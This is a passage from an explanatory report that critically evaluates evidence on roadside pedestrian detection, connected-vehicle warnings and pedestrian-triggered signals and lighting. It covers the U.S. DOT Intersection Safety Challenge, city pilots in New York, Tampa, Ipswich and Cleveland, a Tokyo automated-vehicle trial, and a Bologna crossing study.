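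The scoring also gave teams no reason to express uncertainty. Each team could submit up to three paths per person, with a probability for each, but U.S. DOT averaged the paths into one before measuring the error. If a woman at the kerb is equally likely to wait or to cross at 1.4 m/s, a team that gives each path a probability of one half has an average error of 1.75 metres whatever she does. A team that gives one path all the probability has an error of zero if it is right and 3.5 metres if it is wrong, which also averages 1.75 metres. The first prediction is much more useful to a car, because it is a reason to slow down.

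### Predicting conflicts

In the third task, teams had to state whether each recording would go on to contain a conflict. U.S. DOT defined this as two road users on crossing paths with a time to collision of 1.5 seconds or less. The score, called F2, runs from 0 to 1 and penalises a missed conflict four times as heavily as a false alarm:

F2 = 5TP / (5TP + 4FN + FP)

TP is the number of conflicts the team predicted correctly, FN is the number it missed, and FP is the number of safe recordings it labelled as conflicts. All 13 teams qualified for this task and scored between 0.25 and 0.67, with a mean of 0.47.

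The test set had 41 recordings with a conflict and 144 without. A team that answered "conflict" every time would have found all 41 conflicts and raised 144 false alarms. It would have scored 205/349, or 0.59, which is higher than the average team's score.

The top score is also hard to interpret. A system would score 0.67 if it found 36 of the 41 conflicts and raised 69 false alarms, or if it found 27 conflicts and raised 10 false alarms. The first system would be almost useless for controlling a car, since it would give a false warning in nearly half of all safe scenes, but the second might be a reasonable basis for a gentle warning. Scarano and colleagues do not report the numbers behind the scores, so the best team's system could resemble either one.

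### Night, left turns and blocked views

| Condition | Detection score | Path error | Conflict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.54 | 6.44 m | 0.50 |
| Night | 0.50 | 6.67 m | 0.49 |
| Vehicle turning right | 0.53 | 5.42 m | 0.56 |
| Vehicle turning left | 0.51 | 6.65 m | 0.45 |
| Clear view | 0.52 | 6.54 m | 0.37 |
| View blocked for some sensors | 0.48 | 6.51 m | 0.56 |

Teams did slightly worse at night on all three tasks. Darkness affected their systems much less than it affects the braking systems in ordinary cars, probably because most teams also had lidar or thermal cameras. But the heated vests may have made the dummies easier for thermal cameras to detect than a person in a winter coat would be.

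Left turns were harder than right turns, mainly because paths and conflicts were harder to predict. Where traffic drives on the right, a car turning left follows a longer curve through the junction, so predictions are more likely to be wrong.

Teams unexpectedly scored higher at predicting conflicts when something blocked the view. The most likely explanation is that the blocked scenes contained more conflicts, because F2 rises with the share of conflicts even if the software is no better. For example, a system that always predicts a conflict scores 0.77 when 40% of recordings contain one. Scarano and colleagues do not give the share of conflicts for each condition, so the conflict scores for left and right turns may not be comparable either.

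### Which sensors worked best

U.S. DOT's *Intersection Safety Systems (ISS)* (2026), a set of presentation slides, gives average detection scores by the type of sensor that teams reported using:

| Sensor | Teams that used it | Mean detection score | Drop from day to night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | 1 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Video camera | 11 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Thermal camera | 6 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Lidar | 11 | 0.41 | 0.03 |

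This table is not enough evidence to justify a city buying radar. Only one team used radar, and that team may have done well because of its software or its other sensors. The team's score also fell the most at night, although radar does not depend on light. One obstacle for the other teams was access to the radar data, which, according to the slides, came with proprietary restrictions and needed custom processing.

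The rows for cameras and lidar can barely be used to compare the two sensors. Each was used by 11 of the 13 teams, so at least nine teams used both, and the two averages describe mostly the same entries. The difference between the averages depends on the few teams that used only one of the two.

U.S. DOT also concludes that combining sensors works better than relying on one type. This is plausible because the sensors fail in different conditions, but the evidence is a comparison with at most four teams, which may have been weaker in other ways. A proper test would run the same team's software with and without each sensor. U.S. DOT could have asked for this, because every team had all the data.

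The published scores are anonymous, so a city cannot use them to choose a supplier. The winning methods differed widely. According to U.S. DOT, Ohio State University assumed that everyone would continue in a straight line at constant speed, while the traffic-signal company Miovision used a neural network trained to predict how road users would move, but nobody outside the competition can tell which did better. U.S. DOT's *Intersection Safety Challenge Stage 1B Validation Data* (2026) makes the 41 labelled recordings available to anyone, so researchers could compare new methods on those.

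### From the test site to a street

The Challenge tested software on recordings from the same junction as the training data. In the Ingolstadt recordings described earlier, pedestrian scores fell by half or more when a detector was used at a junction not in its training data, and there is no reason to think these systems would avoid a similar problem. Traffic at the test site was also lighter than on a comparable public road, vehicles went no faster than about 25 mph, and the volunteers were told to follow the traffic rules.

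The dummies may also have distorted the results. Goli and colleagues note that no person was at risk of a collision, so every pedestrian in a dangerous scene was a dummy. Software could learn to associate a stiff figure on a sled with danger, which would not help it on a real street. According to the slides, the dummies could not reproduce the full range of human movement. They gave none of the clues that a real pedestrian may give before crossing, such as glancing at the traffic or leaning forward.

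The competition did not test speed. Teams had three days to process the recordings, whereas a system on the street would have to process its data in real time. A method that takes two seconds per frame could have won a prize, even though its warnings would come too late to prevent a collision.

The greatest difficulty is probably that real conflicts are rare. They occurred in 22% of the test recordings, far more often than they would on any open street. The better of the two hypothetical systems above finds 27 of 41 conflicts and raises a false alarm in 10 of 144 safe scenes. If one scene in 1,000 contained a conflict, that system would give about 100 false warnings for each correct one. Drivers would soon ignore it, and an automated vehicle should ignore it too.

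If each scene lasts one or two minutes, 1,000 scenes take about a day, so that system would raise roughly 70 false alarms a day. A pilot in Peachtree Corners, a city near Atlanta, looks much better, with three false alarms in 72 hours by the supplier's count.

A count of three false alarms in three days does not include missed detections, and a detector that was switched off would have raised no false alarms. The count also means little without the number of people and vehicles that passed, since a quiet crossing offers few chances for error. Three events are too few for a reliable rate. If false alarms occur at random, the count is compatible with a true rate anywhere from one every five days to almost three a day.

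The supplier also has an interest in a low number and may decide what counts as false. If a warning goes off for a man who walks up to the kerb and then waits, one person might call it a false alarm and another a correct detection. An independent check would not be difficult. Someone with no stake in the result could watch separate video of the crossing, list everyone who used it, and compare the list with the detector's log. If the list had 300 people and the detector had registered them all, the city could be fairly confident that the detector missed fewer than 1% of people in those conditions. The sample would need enough children and enough hours of darkness to check the detector's performance separately for each.

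Even this comparison depends on accurate clocks. In New York's evaluation of thermal sensors, a clock was 6 seconds off after three days. In 6 seconds a pedestrian walks more than 8 metres, so at a busy crossing an auditor could easily match a detection to the wrong person. Clock drift would affect live messages much sooner. If the clock drifted steadily, it would have reached the one-second error discussed earlier after half a day. The Challenge avoided this problem by synchronising its devices with a local time server.

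### After the Challenge

U.S. DOT regards the results as encouraging, and in June 2026 it invited bids to build complete systems that detect people, predict conflicts and act on the predictions. The Federal Highway Administration's *Intersection Safety Systems (ISS) Prototyping* (2026), the notice to bidders, calls low-cost roadside sensors promising but lists real-time prediction and the prevention of conflicts as open questions. Anyone could apply, but the three teams that U.S. DOT's *Intersection Safety Systems (ISS) Development* names had all won prizes in Stage 1B:

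| Team | Main sensors | Planned responses | Test track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derq, a traffic-software company | Video cameras, with lidar or radar | Radio messages, electronic signs, signal changes | Virginia Smart Roads; Texas A&M proving grounds |
| University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) | Cameras, lidar and radar, with optional thermal cameras | Lights and sounds, phone alerts, radio messages, longer all-red periods | GoMentum Station, California |
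| University of Michigan | Lidar, with existing cameras where available | Roadside warnings, signal changes, radio messages, alerts to phones and dashboards | Mcity, Michigan |

The Michigan team's partners include General Motors, Ford and Volkswagen, which should make it easier to test whether a car can use the messages. UCLA plans to introduce its system in three steps. The system will at first only record what it would have done, then issue warnings, and finally change the signals where the local agency approves. The first step is a cheap way to count false alarms before they can annoy or endanger anyone, and any city could ask a supplier to start the same way.

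One of the programme's research questions is how far in advance a system can predict a conflict. The Challenge's limit of 1.5 seconds leaves little time to brake. If a message is sent 1.5 seconds before a collision and takes 0.3 seconds to arrive, an automated car that reacts in another 0.3 seconds can just stop from 40 km/h on a dry road. From 50 km/h, it would still hit the pedestrian at about 15 km/h. A human driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react would not have begun to brake at either speed.

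UCLA's announcement *Stopping road collisions before they happen* (1 December 2026) reports that the university has a three-year federal contract worth $5.7 million. The team will start on a closed course, then move to real junctions, and hopes to reduce collisions by 10% to 25%.

It will be hard to tell whether the system meets that goal. Ten junctions with four collisions a year each would have about 80 collisions in the two years before installation. A 25% reduction would bring the total for the two years after installation to about 60, but chance alone can easily produce a difference of that size. A 10% reduction, to 72, would be impossible to distinguish from chance, and only a fraction of the collisions involve pedestrians. The team will probably have to rely on near misses, which are far more common. If the system's own sensors count them, someone will need to check the counts against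 independent video, because a sensor that fails to detect a pedestrian will also fail to record any near miss involving that person.

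## Street trials with connected and automated vehicles

A street trial tests the whole chain from roadside sensor to slowing car, including how the driver or software responds to a message.

In trials with human drivers, researchers usually run the warning system in both an active mode, which warns the driver, and a silent mode, which only records when it would have given a warning. If drivers brake sooner or harder in active mode than in silent mode, the warnings are probably the reason.

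In September 2015 the U.S. Department of Transportation chose New York, Tampa and Wyoming for a national programme of connected-vehicle pilots. New York and Tampa tested pedestrian warnings.

### Twenty warnings in New York

New York's transportation department installed 470 roadside units and fitted radios and warning devices to 3,000 vehicles in city fleets, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *NYC Connected Vehicle Pilot Found That 83 Percent of Participants Felt Safer* (2022). The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Connected Vehicle Pilot Deployment Program* (2018) gives an estimated cost of $23.5 million. Thermal sensors monitored crossings with traffic signals for pedestrians, and a roadside unit alerted approaching cars.

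From January to November 2021, the pilot recorded 189,374 warnings and other events, very few of which concerned pedestrians. In *Connected Vehicle Pilot Deployment Program Phase 3*, Talas, Opie and colleagues (2021) found 20 usable pedestrian warnings from January to September, excluding May. The devices generated roughly 2,000 speed warnings for every usable pedestrian warning.

The 20 warnings cannot show whether the system helped, because Talas and colleagues had nothing to compare the warned drivers with. January to April was meant to provide a baseline, but faults involving the signal controllers' security certificates blocked the signal messages until late April, and the devices produced no pedestrian warnings in those months. The control group, whose warnings were silent, had none at any time.

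Two of the 20 drivers braked hard after the warning, meaning that they decelerated at more than 2 m/s². This threshold is the lowest that Talas and colleagues found in earlier research, and less than a third of the firm braking assumed in the calculations above. They also report that all the warned drivers slowed down, but drivers approaching a city junction often slow down anyway, for a turn, a queue or a person they have already seen.

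The message indicated only that someone was somewhere in the crossing. The system did not record where people walked, so the researchers could not calculate how close any car came to hitting a pedestrian. As explained earlier, such a message also does little to help drivers at a busy crossing.

The count may have been low partly because the sensors missed some people. They had to be set up for one main walking direction, and New Yorkers often cross at an angle (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2022). The system's rules for when to warn a driver and the number of crossings with sensors must also have limited the total. A shortage of pedestrians is an unlikely cause in a city like New York.

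The pilot obtained clearer results from warnings that depended only on the signal. It recorded 2,073 warnings to drivers who seemed likely to run a red light. Active warnings led to about 152 fewer likely violations per 1,000 warnings than silent ones (95% confidence interval 88 to 216). The measure is crude because it counts as a likely violation any driver who did not stop completely, including one who slowed until the light turned green. Even so, the result suggests that drivers respond to messages from connected signals, and a car that stops at a red light is less of a danger to people crossing.

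### A simulated gain of 1.8 seconds

Talas and colleagues also simulated the pedestrian warning and measured the 15th percentile of time to collision, the value that the closest 15% of encounters fall below. Over eight runs, the warning raised this value by an average of 1.80 seconds, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.27 to 2.33. A car at 40 km/h covers 20 metres in 1.8 seconds, which is more than the 12 metres the automated car in the earlier example needed to stop.

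The interval reflects how much the result varied between runs. It does not account for the possibility that real drivers behave differently from simulated ones or that real equipment fails to send the warning.

The pilot produced both simulated and street results for four other warnings, all about other vehicles. The figures below are changes in the same measure, in seconds, with 95% confidence intervals.

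| Warning | Simulation | Street |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in the crossing | +1.80 (1.27 to 2.33) | No comparison possible |
| Slow or stopped vehicle ahead | +1.60 (−0.23 to 3.43) | +0.20 (−0.03 to 0.43) |
| Hard braking ahead | +1.58 (−0.50 to 3.67) | −0.90 (−1.93 to 0.14) |
| Vehicle in the blind spot | +2.43 (1.80 to 3.06) | −0.10 (−1.12 to 0.93) |
| Unsafe lane change | +2.03 (0.88 to 3.19) | +0.27 (−0.06 to 0.59) |

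None of the four street results differs significantly from zero, and all are far below the simulated gains. For blind-spot and lane-change warnings, the street and simulated intervals do not overlap. The street samples were tiny, with 10 to 15 close encounters for each of the last three warnings, but the pattern is a good reason to doubt the simulated gain for pedestrians.

On the street, warnings about vehicles on crossing paths at junctions raised the measure by 2.95 seconds, a large gain. The team did not simulate these warnings. The result was statistically significant and came from 29 close encounters out of 2,666 warnings.

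### One person crossing in Tampa

Tampa tested its pedestrian warning at a mid-block crossing between the county courthouse and its main parking garage. The Tampa Hillsborough Expressway Authority, which ran the pilot, had planned to locate pedestrians by their phones. *Keeping the Green Wave Going* (Frey and Novosad, 2019) explains that phone positions were too slow and imprecise for safety warnings, so the authority installed lidar to track people on the crossing. Phone positioning also caused problems in New York, where three-quarters of the 24 people who tested an app for guiding blind pedestrians received inaccurate location information at least once.

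More than 5,000 people expressed interest in the Tampa pilot and about 1,100 had their cars fitted, but on average only 536 of the cars were regularly in the area. The pandemic reduced traffic further from March 2020.

The Volpe Center, a federal transport research centre, evaluated the pilot independently. Lam, Chupp and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Impact Assessment of THEA Connected Vehicle Pilot Safety Applications*, analysed 8,073 alerts from March 2019 to June 2020, of which 12 concerned pedestrians. They used each car's recorded movements to check whether the alert was justified:

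| Pedestrian alerts | Number |
|---|---|
| Recorded | 12 |
| With data on the car's movements | 9 |
| Valid: car approaching, with a person on the crossing or on the pavement beside it | 5 |
| With a person actually crossing | 1 |
| Shown to a driver | 0 |

In the four invalid cases, the car was not approaching the crossing or was still at least a block away. In four of the five valid cases, the pedestrian was standing on the pavement. In the fifth, a person was crossing at 1.9 m/s while a car 1.9 seconds away accelerated from 11 km/h. A warning might have been useful then, but all 12 alerts were silent. Data on this driver's response were also missing.

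The U.S. Department of Transportation (2022) nevertheless reports that about half of the drivers in a small survey thought the pedestrian warning had helped them avoid a collision. Either some displayed warnings never reached the evaluators' database, or drivers confused one warning with another. Either way, the survey is weak evidence that the pedestrian warning worked.

The evaluation also found problems that would affect pedestrian warnings, including errors in the car's estimate of its own position. Lam and colleagues examined 359 alerts about driving the wrong way onto an expressway, which remained after computer filters had rejected more than 5,000 others as invalid. The satellite position was off in 288 of the 359, and the car's recorded heading was wrong in another 56. Even if a roadside sensor locates a pedestrian perfectly, the warning will be wrong if the car's estimated position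 is in the wrong lane.

Drivers may also fail to react to warnings. Warnings to slow down for a sharp bend on an exit ramp were common enough to analyse, with 232 silent and 352 active cases. Drivers slowed slightly harder after active warnings, at 0.75 m/s² compared with 0.62, but the difference was not statistically significant. However, Lam and colleagues sorted the cases into 13 groups by speed and compared the two sets of group averages without pairing groups of the same speed. The large differences between fast and slow groups could have hidden a modest effect.

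### Twenty-one prevented crashes

Mass Transit's *Tampa Hillsborough Expressway Authority concludes THEA CV Pilot project* (2022) reports a much more favourable conclusion from the expressway authority, which claims that the $27 million pilot prevented 21 potential pedestrian crashes.

The two counts come from different periods, so this does not directly contradict the independent evaluation. The evaluation covered Phase 3. *Connected Vehicle Pilot Project Review*, a set of slides by the authority's planning director, Frey (2022), assigns the 21 crashes to Phase 4, a later stage with newer equipment and cars supplied by Honda, Hyundai and Toyota.

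The methods also differ. Lam and colleagues checked where the car and the pedestrian were at each alert, and would have concluded that the system helped only if drivers reacted differently to active and silent alerts. Frey's slides give no method, but his comment in the authority's announcement suggests he just counted warnings: "All of these alerts represent a person that avoided a traffic incident." The announcement presents the pedestrian figure as crashes prevented, but lists 19 red-light warnings only as warnings.

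A warning prevents a crash only if the crash would otherwise have happened. Phase 4 had just over 170 vehicles according to Frey's slides, but 600 according to Hada's slides on Toyota's part in the project. If 21 of them had been about to hit someone, that would be one vehicle in 8 or one in 29, over a phase of at most two years.

For comparison, the United States has nearly 300 million registered vehicles and about 7,000 pedestrian deaths a year. Assuming ten injuries for every death, about one vehicle in 4,000 hits a pedestrian each year, or one in 2,000 over two years. The Tampa drivers would have been some 70 to 250 times as dangerous as the average. It is much more likely that most of the 21 warnings concerned people in no danger.

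If the mix of alerts was the same as in Phase 3, only two or three of the 21 came while someone was crossing. The newer equipment may have done better, but drivers still reported errors. Novosad (2022), in *THEA CV Pilot Participant Survey Results*, collected 96 responses from Phase 4 participants. One driver wrote that the pedestrian warning came when nobody was in the crossing, and another that it came after the person had safely crossed. False alerts were the most common concern about the technology overall.

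### How large a conclusive trial would have to be

Pedestrian warnings are rare because they require a car with a working radio to approach a crossing with a working sensor while someone is on it or about to step onto it. The car must also be moving fast enough to trigger the warning. Even when a warning occurs, the logs may be incomplete. In Tampa, three of the 12 pedestrian alerts had no data on the car's movements.

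The 3,000 vehicles in New York received 20 pedestrian warnings from June to September, or five a month. At that rate, a single vehicle would receive one about every 50 years.

The number of warnings a trial needs depends on what it measures. Suppose drivers brake hard after 10% of silent warnings and 20% of active ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

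n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

warnings, where p₁ and p₂ are the two proportions. This gives 196, or about 400 warnings in total. New York's fleet would take almost seven years to produce them.

Near misses indicate safety more directly but are much rarer. In New York, 2,666 warnings about crossing vehicles yielded 29 close encounters. If pedestrian warnings yielded close encounters at the same rate, collecting 29 would take 44 years.

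Crashes are even rarer. To reliably detect a 25% reduction, a trial would need about 220 pedestrian crashes among unwarned drivers and 165 among an equal number of warned drivers.

| What the trial compares | What it needs | Time with New York's 3,000 vehicles | Vehicles needed to finish in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard braking after 10% or 20% of warnings | 400 warnings | 7 years | 20,000 |
| Near misses | 2,700 warnings | 44 years | 130,000 |
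| Crashes, with a 25% reduction | 385 crashes | Almost 600 years | 1.8 million |

The first two rows would improve if more crossings had sensors, because each vehicle would receive more warnings. The last row is too optimistic because it counts every crash as happening at a crossing with a sensor, but most pedestrian deaths occur away from intersections. It is based on the rough national rate of one crash a year per 4,000 vehicles.

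No city is likely to run a trial with 1.8 million vehicles. The crash results in Tampa's own evaluation were also mixed. Crashes are so rare that longer study periods are needed, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Before-and-After Study of Connected Vehicle Applications Reveals Mobility Benefits in Travel Time*. Privacy rules can make effects on crashes even harder to measure. New York's pilot removed details that would have identified its vehicles, so Talas and colleagues could not tell which crashes in police records involved those vehicles. They had to analyse crashes across the whole city, where 3,000 vehicles could have had only a marginal effect.

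### More warnings from fewer vehicles

An Australian trial collected thousands of pedestrian warnings from a few hundred cars. The Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads' *Ipswich Connected Vehicle Pilot Safety Evaluation* (2022) describes how 355 drivers in Ipswich, near Brisbane, used their own cars with added radios and displays for nine months, starting in September 2020. Most saw warnings for six months and none for the other three, in random order. A control group of 35 never saw any.

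At 29 junctions with traffic signals, the system warned drivers about pedestrians and cyclists who might be crossing. It displayed 12,884 warnings, or about seven per driver per month. Some drivers may have received two at the same junction, one on the approach and one past the stop line. Even allowing for this, each driver received warnings at least 2,000 times as often as a vehicle in New York's pilot.

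Drivers who saw the warnings approached 1.2% more slowly on average, a small but statistically significant difference. For a driver at 40 km/h who takes 1.5 seconds to react, this reduces the stopping distance from 25.5 metres to about 25.1 metres. The average may combine a few drivers who slowed a lot for someone they had not noticed with many who kept their speed because nobody was in their way.

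The evaluation estimated the effect on crashes using a standard model in which the number of serious crashes varies with a power of speed. With a fourth power, which is common for fatal crashes, a 1.2% lower speed means about 5% fewer crashes. The estimated reductions ranged from 3% to 11% of the relevant crashes, depending on the warning, if every vehicle in the region had the system. These reductions are model estimates and were not observed in the trial. The model also describes changes in general traffic speed, so it may not apply to a brief slowdown after a warning.

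As in New York, drivers responded more clearly to warnings based on the traffic signal. Ipswich drivers who received red-light warnings ran 22% fewer red lights.

Buses offer another way to collect more data because they pass the same crossings every day. In Cleveland, the Federal Transit Administration tested pedestrian warnings on 24 buses at three crossings during six months of normal service, using thermal cameras to improve detection. Drivers braked in response to pedestrian warnings significantly more often, and their average reaction time fell. The agency reasonably infers that collisions would become less likely, although the trial measured braking rather than collisions. Bus drivers are also professionals on familiar routes, so other drivers may respond differently.

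For a city with a limited budget, the Cleveland design is more promising than New York's, because a few buses that pass a sensor many times a day can produce more useful data than thousands of vehicles that rarely pass one. The city would still need to record some warnings without giving them to drivers, for comparison, and to have an independent count of missed pedestrians.

### An automated vehicle in Tokyo

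An automated vehicle removes the uncertainty over whether a distracted driver, or one tired of false alarms, will respond to a warning. But its software must be designed to use roadside detections, and a trial must show what the vehicle would have done without them.

In *How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety?*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a roadside unit on the campus of the Institute of Science Tokyo. A lidar at a junction monitored an area partly hidden from approaching vehicles. When a car came within 25 metres, a roadside computer took over the driving by sending steering and speed commands over Wi-Fi. The trial used one real vehicle, with its own lidar and driving software, and a second that existed only in the roadside computer. This let the researchers test a conflict between two cars without risking a collision on a campus full of pedestrians.

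The researchers compared two ways of using the roadside lidar. In one, the roadside computer controlled both cars. In the other, the computer sent its detections to the cars, and each car's own software decided how to drive.

| Measure | Car's software in control | Roadside computer in control |
|---|---|---|
| Gap left between the stopped car and the pedestrian | 3.2 m | 8.5 m |
| Time to decide on an action | 74 ms | 42 ms |
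| Time spent stopped | 6.8 s | 4.5 s |
| Total time to pass through the junction | 15.2 s | 12.1 s |

In both versions of the trial, the car received the roadside detections, detected the pedestrian and braked. This shows that an automated vehicle can act on information from a roadside unit, but not how much that information helped. Measuring the benefit would have required a third version in which the car relied only on its own sensors.

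The gap grew by 5.3 metres, and almost all of that increase must come from how early and how gently each program braked, not from faster computing. The roadside computer saved 32 milliseconds per decision, in which a car at 40 km/h travels less than 0.4 metres. A developer could probably program the car's own software to stop earlier too.

Detecting the person took about 29 milliseconds, sending the message 9, deciding 42, and getting the car to respond 100. The total of 0.18 seconds is well under the 0.6 seconds allowed for message and reaction in the earlier examples, but it excludes the time needed to join the Wi-Fi network. If joining takes one second, a car at 40 km/h covers 11 of the 25 metres before the roadside unit can help, leaving 14 metres for a stop that needs 12. At 50 km/h, it would have 11 metres left and need 18. The car's own software remains in control until the connection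 is ready.

Yu and colleagues report averages from repeated runs, but not the number of runs, the distance driven or how often a person had to intervene. The results therefore don't indicate how reliable the system would be over months on a public road.

They also simulated three real junctions in Fukuoka, Hyogo and Tokushima, with 6 automated cars among 20 vehicles. Across 2,000 passages by automated cars, central control led to fewer conflicts than software that relied on each car's own sensors. The centrally controlled cars had both the roadside detections and a shared plan, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

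A test track could isolate the effect of the detections in very few runs, because researchers can create the dangerous situation at will. They could drive an automated car at 40 km/h past a parked van while a dummy steps out 10 metres ahead, with the roadside messages on for ten runs and off for ten, in random order. By the earlier calculation, the car should hit the dummy at about 20 km/h without messages and stop well short with them. If the car hit the dummy in all ten runs without messages and in none with them, the probability of that result arising by chance would be less than 1 in 180,000. The test would not measure how often the situation arises on real streets, but it would show whether the car can use the message when it does.

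### Whether robotaxis use roadside data

None of these trials included a commercial robotaxi, so they do not establish whether robotaxi companies in the United States or China use roadside detections. The trials used city fleet vehicles in New York; private cars, buses and streetcars in Tampa; private cars in Ipswich; buses in Cleveland; and a research vehicle in Tokyo.

Neither a partnership between a city and a robotaxi company nor a radio in the car would show that the car responds to messages from roadside equipment. The software could receive and record a message without changing the car's speed. The *CoSel* simulations suggested that driving software trained on recorded journeys may do this.

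A company also has a practical reason not to depend on roadside data. Its cars must drive safely through junctions that have no sensors or where the equipment has failed. The cars might still use the data as an extra reason to slow down, with little risk if they never treated the absence of a message as proof that the road was clear.

A city that expects robotaxis to benefit from its equipment could ask their operator for driving logs from the equipped junctions. The logs would need to include the times when each message arrived, when the car's own sensors first detected the same pedestrian, and when the car began to slow. If the car regularly slowed after the message arrived but before its own sensors detected the pedestrian, the operator is using the city's data.

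## Before-and-after studies of crossings in everyday use

Signals, lamps and beacons that respond to pedestrians act on all approaching vehicles, including those without a radio, so researchers can measure their effect at a single crossing within weeks.

### Placing, cancelling and extending a call

At many American junctions, the signal shows "Walk" only after a button or sensor sends a request, known as a call. The sensor is aimed at the pavement beside the kerb and needs a delay, or it would place a call for everyone who walks past. Phoenix chose 4 seconds, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Evaluation of Automated Pedestrian Detection at Signalized Intersections* (2001). At 1.2 m/s, a passer-by covers 4.8 metres in that time and has usually left the detection zone. Even so, 182 of the sensor's 376 calls in Phoenix were false, and each false call can stop traffic when nobody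 is waiting to cross.

If the person crosses early or walks away, the controller can cancel the call. The Florida Department of Transportation's *Integration of a Robust Automated Pedestrian Detection System for Signalized Intersections* describes a field test in which the equipment detected 98% of such departures and cancelled the call in 97% of cases. Cancelling spares drivers an unnecessary red light, but it can also remove a signal someone still needs. On hot days in Phoenix, people waited in the shade outside the detection zone. A controller that cancelled calls at once would have dropped the request of anyone who triggered the sensor and then stepped into the shade. Traffic Control Corp's *Pedestrian Detection*, a guide from an equipment supplier, mentions a field evaluation in which the controller waited 30 seconds before dropping a call. A city could also let the sensor cancel only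 its own calls, not those made with the push button.

Extending the crossing time requires a second sensor, aimed at the road. In Los Angeles, the controller added time in steps of 0.2 seconds, up to 6 seconds, while anyone remained in the crossing. During the added time, the pedestrian signal showed "Don't Walk" and the cross traffic stayed on red. The extension allowed for a walking speed of 0.9 m/s instead of 1.2 m/s, or about 24 seconds instead of 18 on a 22-metre crossing. This use of a detector tolerates errors best, because a slow walker whom the sensor misses still gets the standard time.

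British Puffin crossings use a pressure mat or an infrared sensor to place and cancel requests to cross, and may have another sensor to extend the crossing time. When Victoria, Australia, converted an ordinary signal to a Puffin, 10% fewer people started to cross before the "Walk" signal. A trial in Växjö, Sweden, had similar results and also recorded fewer conflicts with vehicles. As many as half of pedestrians refused to use a related Dutch system. These results concern behaviour rather than crashes. *Assessment of Developmental and Pre-deployment Advanced Technologies*, a federal review from about 2008, found no crash evaluation of automated pedestrian detection.

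### How often people press the button

One argument for automatic detection is that many pedestrians don't press the button. The Federal Highway Administration cites research from 1985 in which only about half did. Traffic Control Corp quotes a range of 34% to 42%, but this is the share of signal cycles with a pedestrian present in which anyone pressed the button.

Avelar and Cicchino (2024), in *Factors influencing road user behaviors and motivations around pedestrian hybrid beacons*, analysed a week of video from each of 15 crossings in North Carolina. Some had rectangular rapid flashing beacons, yellow lights below the crossing sign that start flashing as soon as someone presses the button. Others had pedestrian hybrid beacons, which go through two yellow phases before showing drivers a solid red light. People pressed the button 80% of the times they crossed at flashing beacons, but 56%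 at hybrid beacons. A likely reason is the wait, which was 52% shorter at flashing beacons for people who pressed the button, according to IIHS's *Long wait times may cause walkers to bypass pedestrian crossing beacons* (2025).

| Device | Average share of drivers yielding, button pressed | Button not pressed |
|---|---|---|
| Flashing beacon | 60% | 33% |
| Hybrid beacon | 44% | 18% |

Triggering the beacon automatically would probably increase yielding much less than these figures suggest, because people mostly skip the button when no car is near. Among crossings where at least one driver had room to stop, people had pressed the button in about 95% at flashing beacons and 77% at hybrid beacons. If a detector had triggered the beacon for the rest, and drivers had yielded as often as they did when someone pressed the button, average yielding would have risen from 58% to 60% at flashing beacons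 and from 38% to 44% at hybrid beacons. The gain could be somewhat larger, because more cars arrive while people who pressed the button wait, which inflates the 95% and 77% figures. Detectors should help most where people cannot find or reach the button, for example because of impaired vision.

### Los Angeles, Phoenix and Rochester

The Federal Highway Administration study filmed four push-button crossings for 15 hours before and 15 hours after engineers added microwave or infrared detectors. The number of people who started to cross on a steady "Don't Walk" fell by 81%. The researchers could count conflicts at three of the crossings. Conflicts there fell by 89% in the first half of the crossing and by 42% in the second half, and conflicts with right-turning vehicles fell by 40%.

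The clearest result is from Los Angeles, where pedestrians were given extra crossing time and the share still in the road after the cross traffic had a green light fell from 16% to 7%. This is good evidence because the controller acted directly on that outcome by keeping the cross traffic's light red for longer.

The conflict figures are harder to interpret. The researchers counted a conflict whenever a driver or pedestrian slowed or stopped so that the other could proceed. That includes a turning driver who properly gives way, so part of a fall in conflicts could be fewer drivers giving way. At one Rochester crossing, conflicts fell significantly although as many people as before started on "Don't Walk". The detector was supposed to reduce conflicts by changing when people start, so something else may have changed between the two recordings.

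Conditions evidently differed between the hours of filming. In Los Angeles, 287 people an hour used the crossing before the change, 133 during the infrared test and 322 during the microwave test. The study had no comparison crossings without new detectors to show whether conflicts were falling anyway. Filming also took place only in daylight and dry weather, so the study provides no evidence about crossings after dark, when most American pedestrian deaths occur.

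### A lit crossing in Bologna

Pazzini, Cameli and colleagues (2024), in *Video-Based Analysis of a Smart Lighting Warning System for Pedestrian Safety*, studied one crossing in Bologna at night for five months. A movement sensor at the kerb triggered orange flashing beacons. The crossing also had LED lamps on six-metre poles aimed at the stripes and LED strips in the kerbs, which could shine steadily or flash. The team tried six combinations and the ordinary street lamp alone, each for 20 days. The four for which they report the share of vehicles stopping were:

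| Equipment | Encounters with a pedestrian | Average speed | Vehicles that stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary street lamp | 42 | 43 km/h | 26% |
| Lamp and beacons | 27 | 28 km/h | 56% |
| Lamp, beacons, LED lamps and steady strips | 117 | 20 km/h | 85% |
| Lamp, beacons, LED lamps and flashing strips | 90 | 40 km/h | 27% |

The rise from 26% to 85% is far too large to be due to chance, even with 42 encounters in the smaller group. But its cause is uncertain, because the whole benefit disappeared in the last row, where the only change to the equipment was that the strips flashed. Pazzini and colleagues suggest that drivers did not slow down when everything flashed because they felt confident of spotting anyone. It is at least as plausible that the 20-day periods differed in other ways. The combinations seem to have been tested one after another, so the season, the traffic and the mix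 of pedestrians could all have changed along with the lights.

The paper is also inconsistent about which version worked. In its list of combinations, the 85% result came from steady strips, but in its conclusion, it came from flashing ones. On these figures, a city that copied the wrong version could pay for all the equipment and gain almost nothing.

The researchers who coded the videos knew which lights were on, and the study had no comparison crossing. Twenty days is also too short to tell whether drivers would still respond after a year. New lights attract attention partly because they are new, and this novelty effect can fade.

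### Lights in random order

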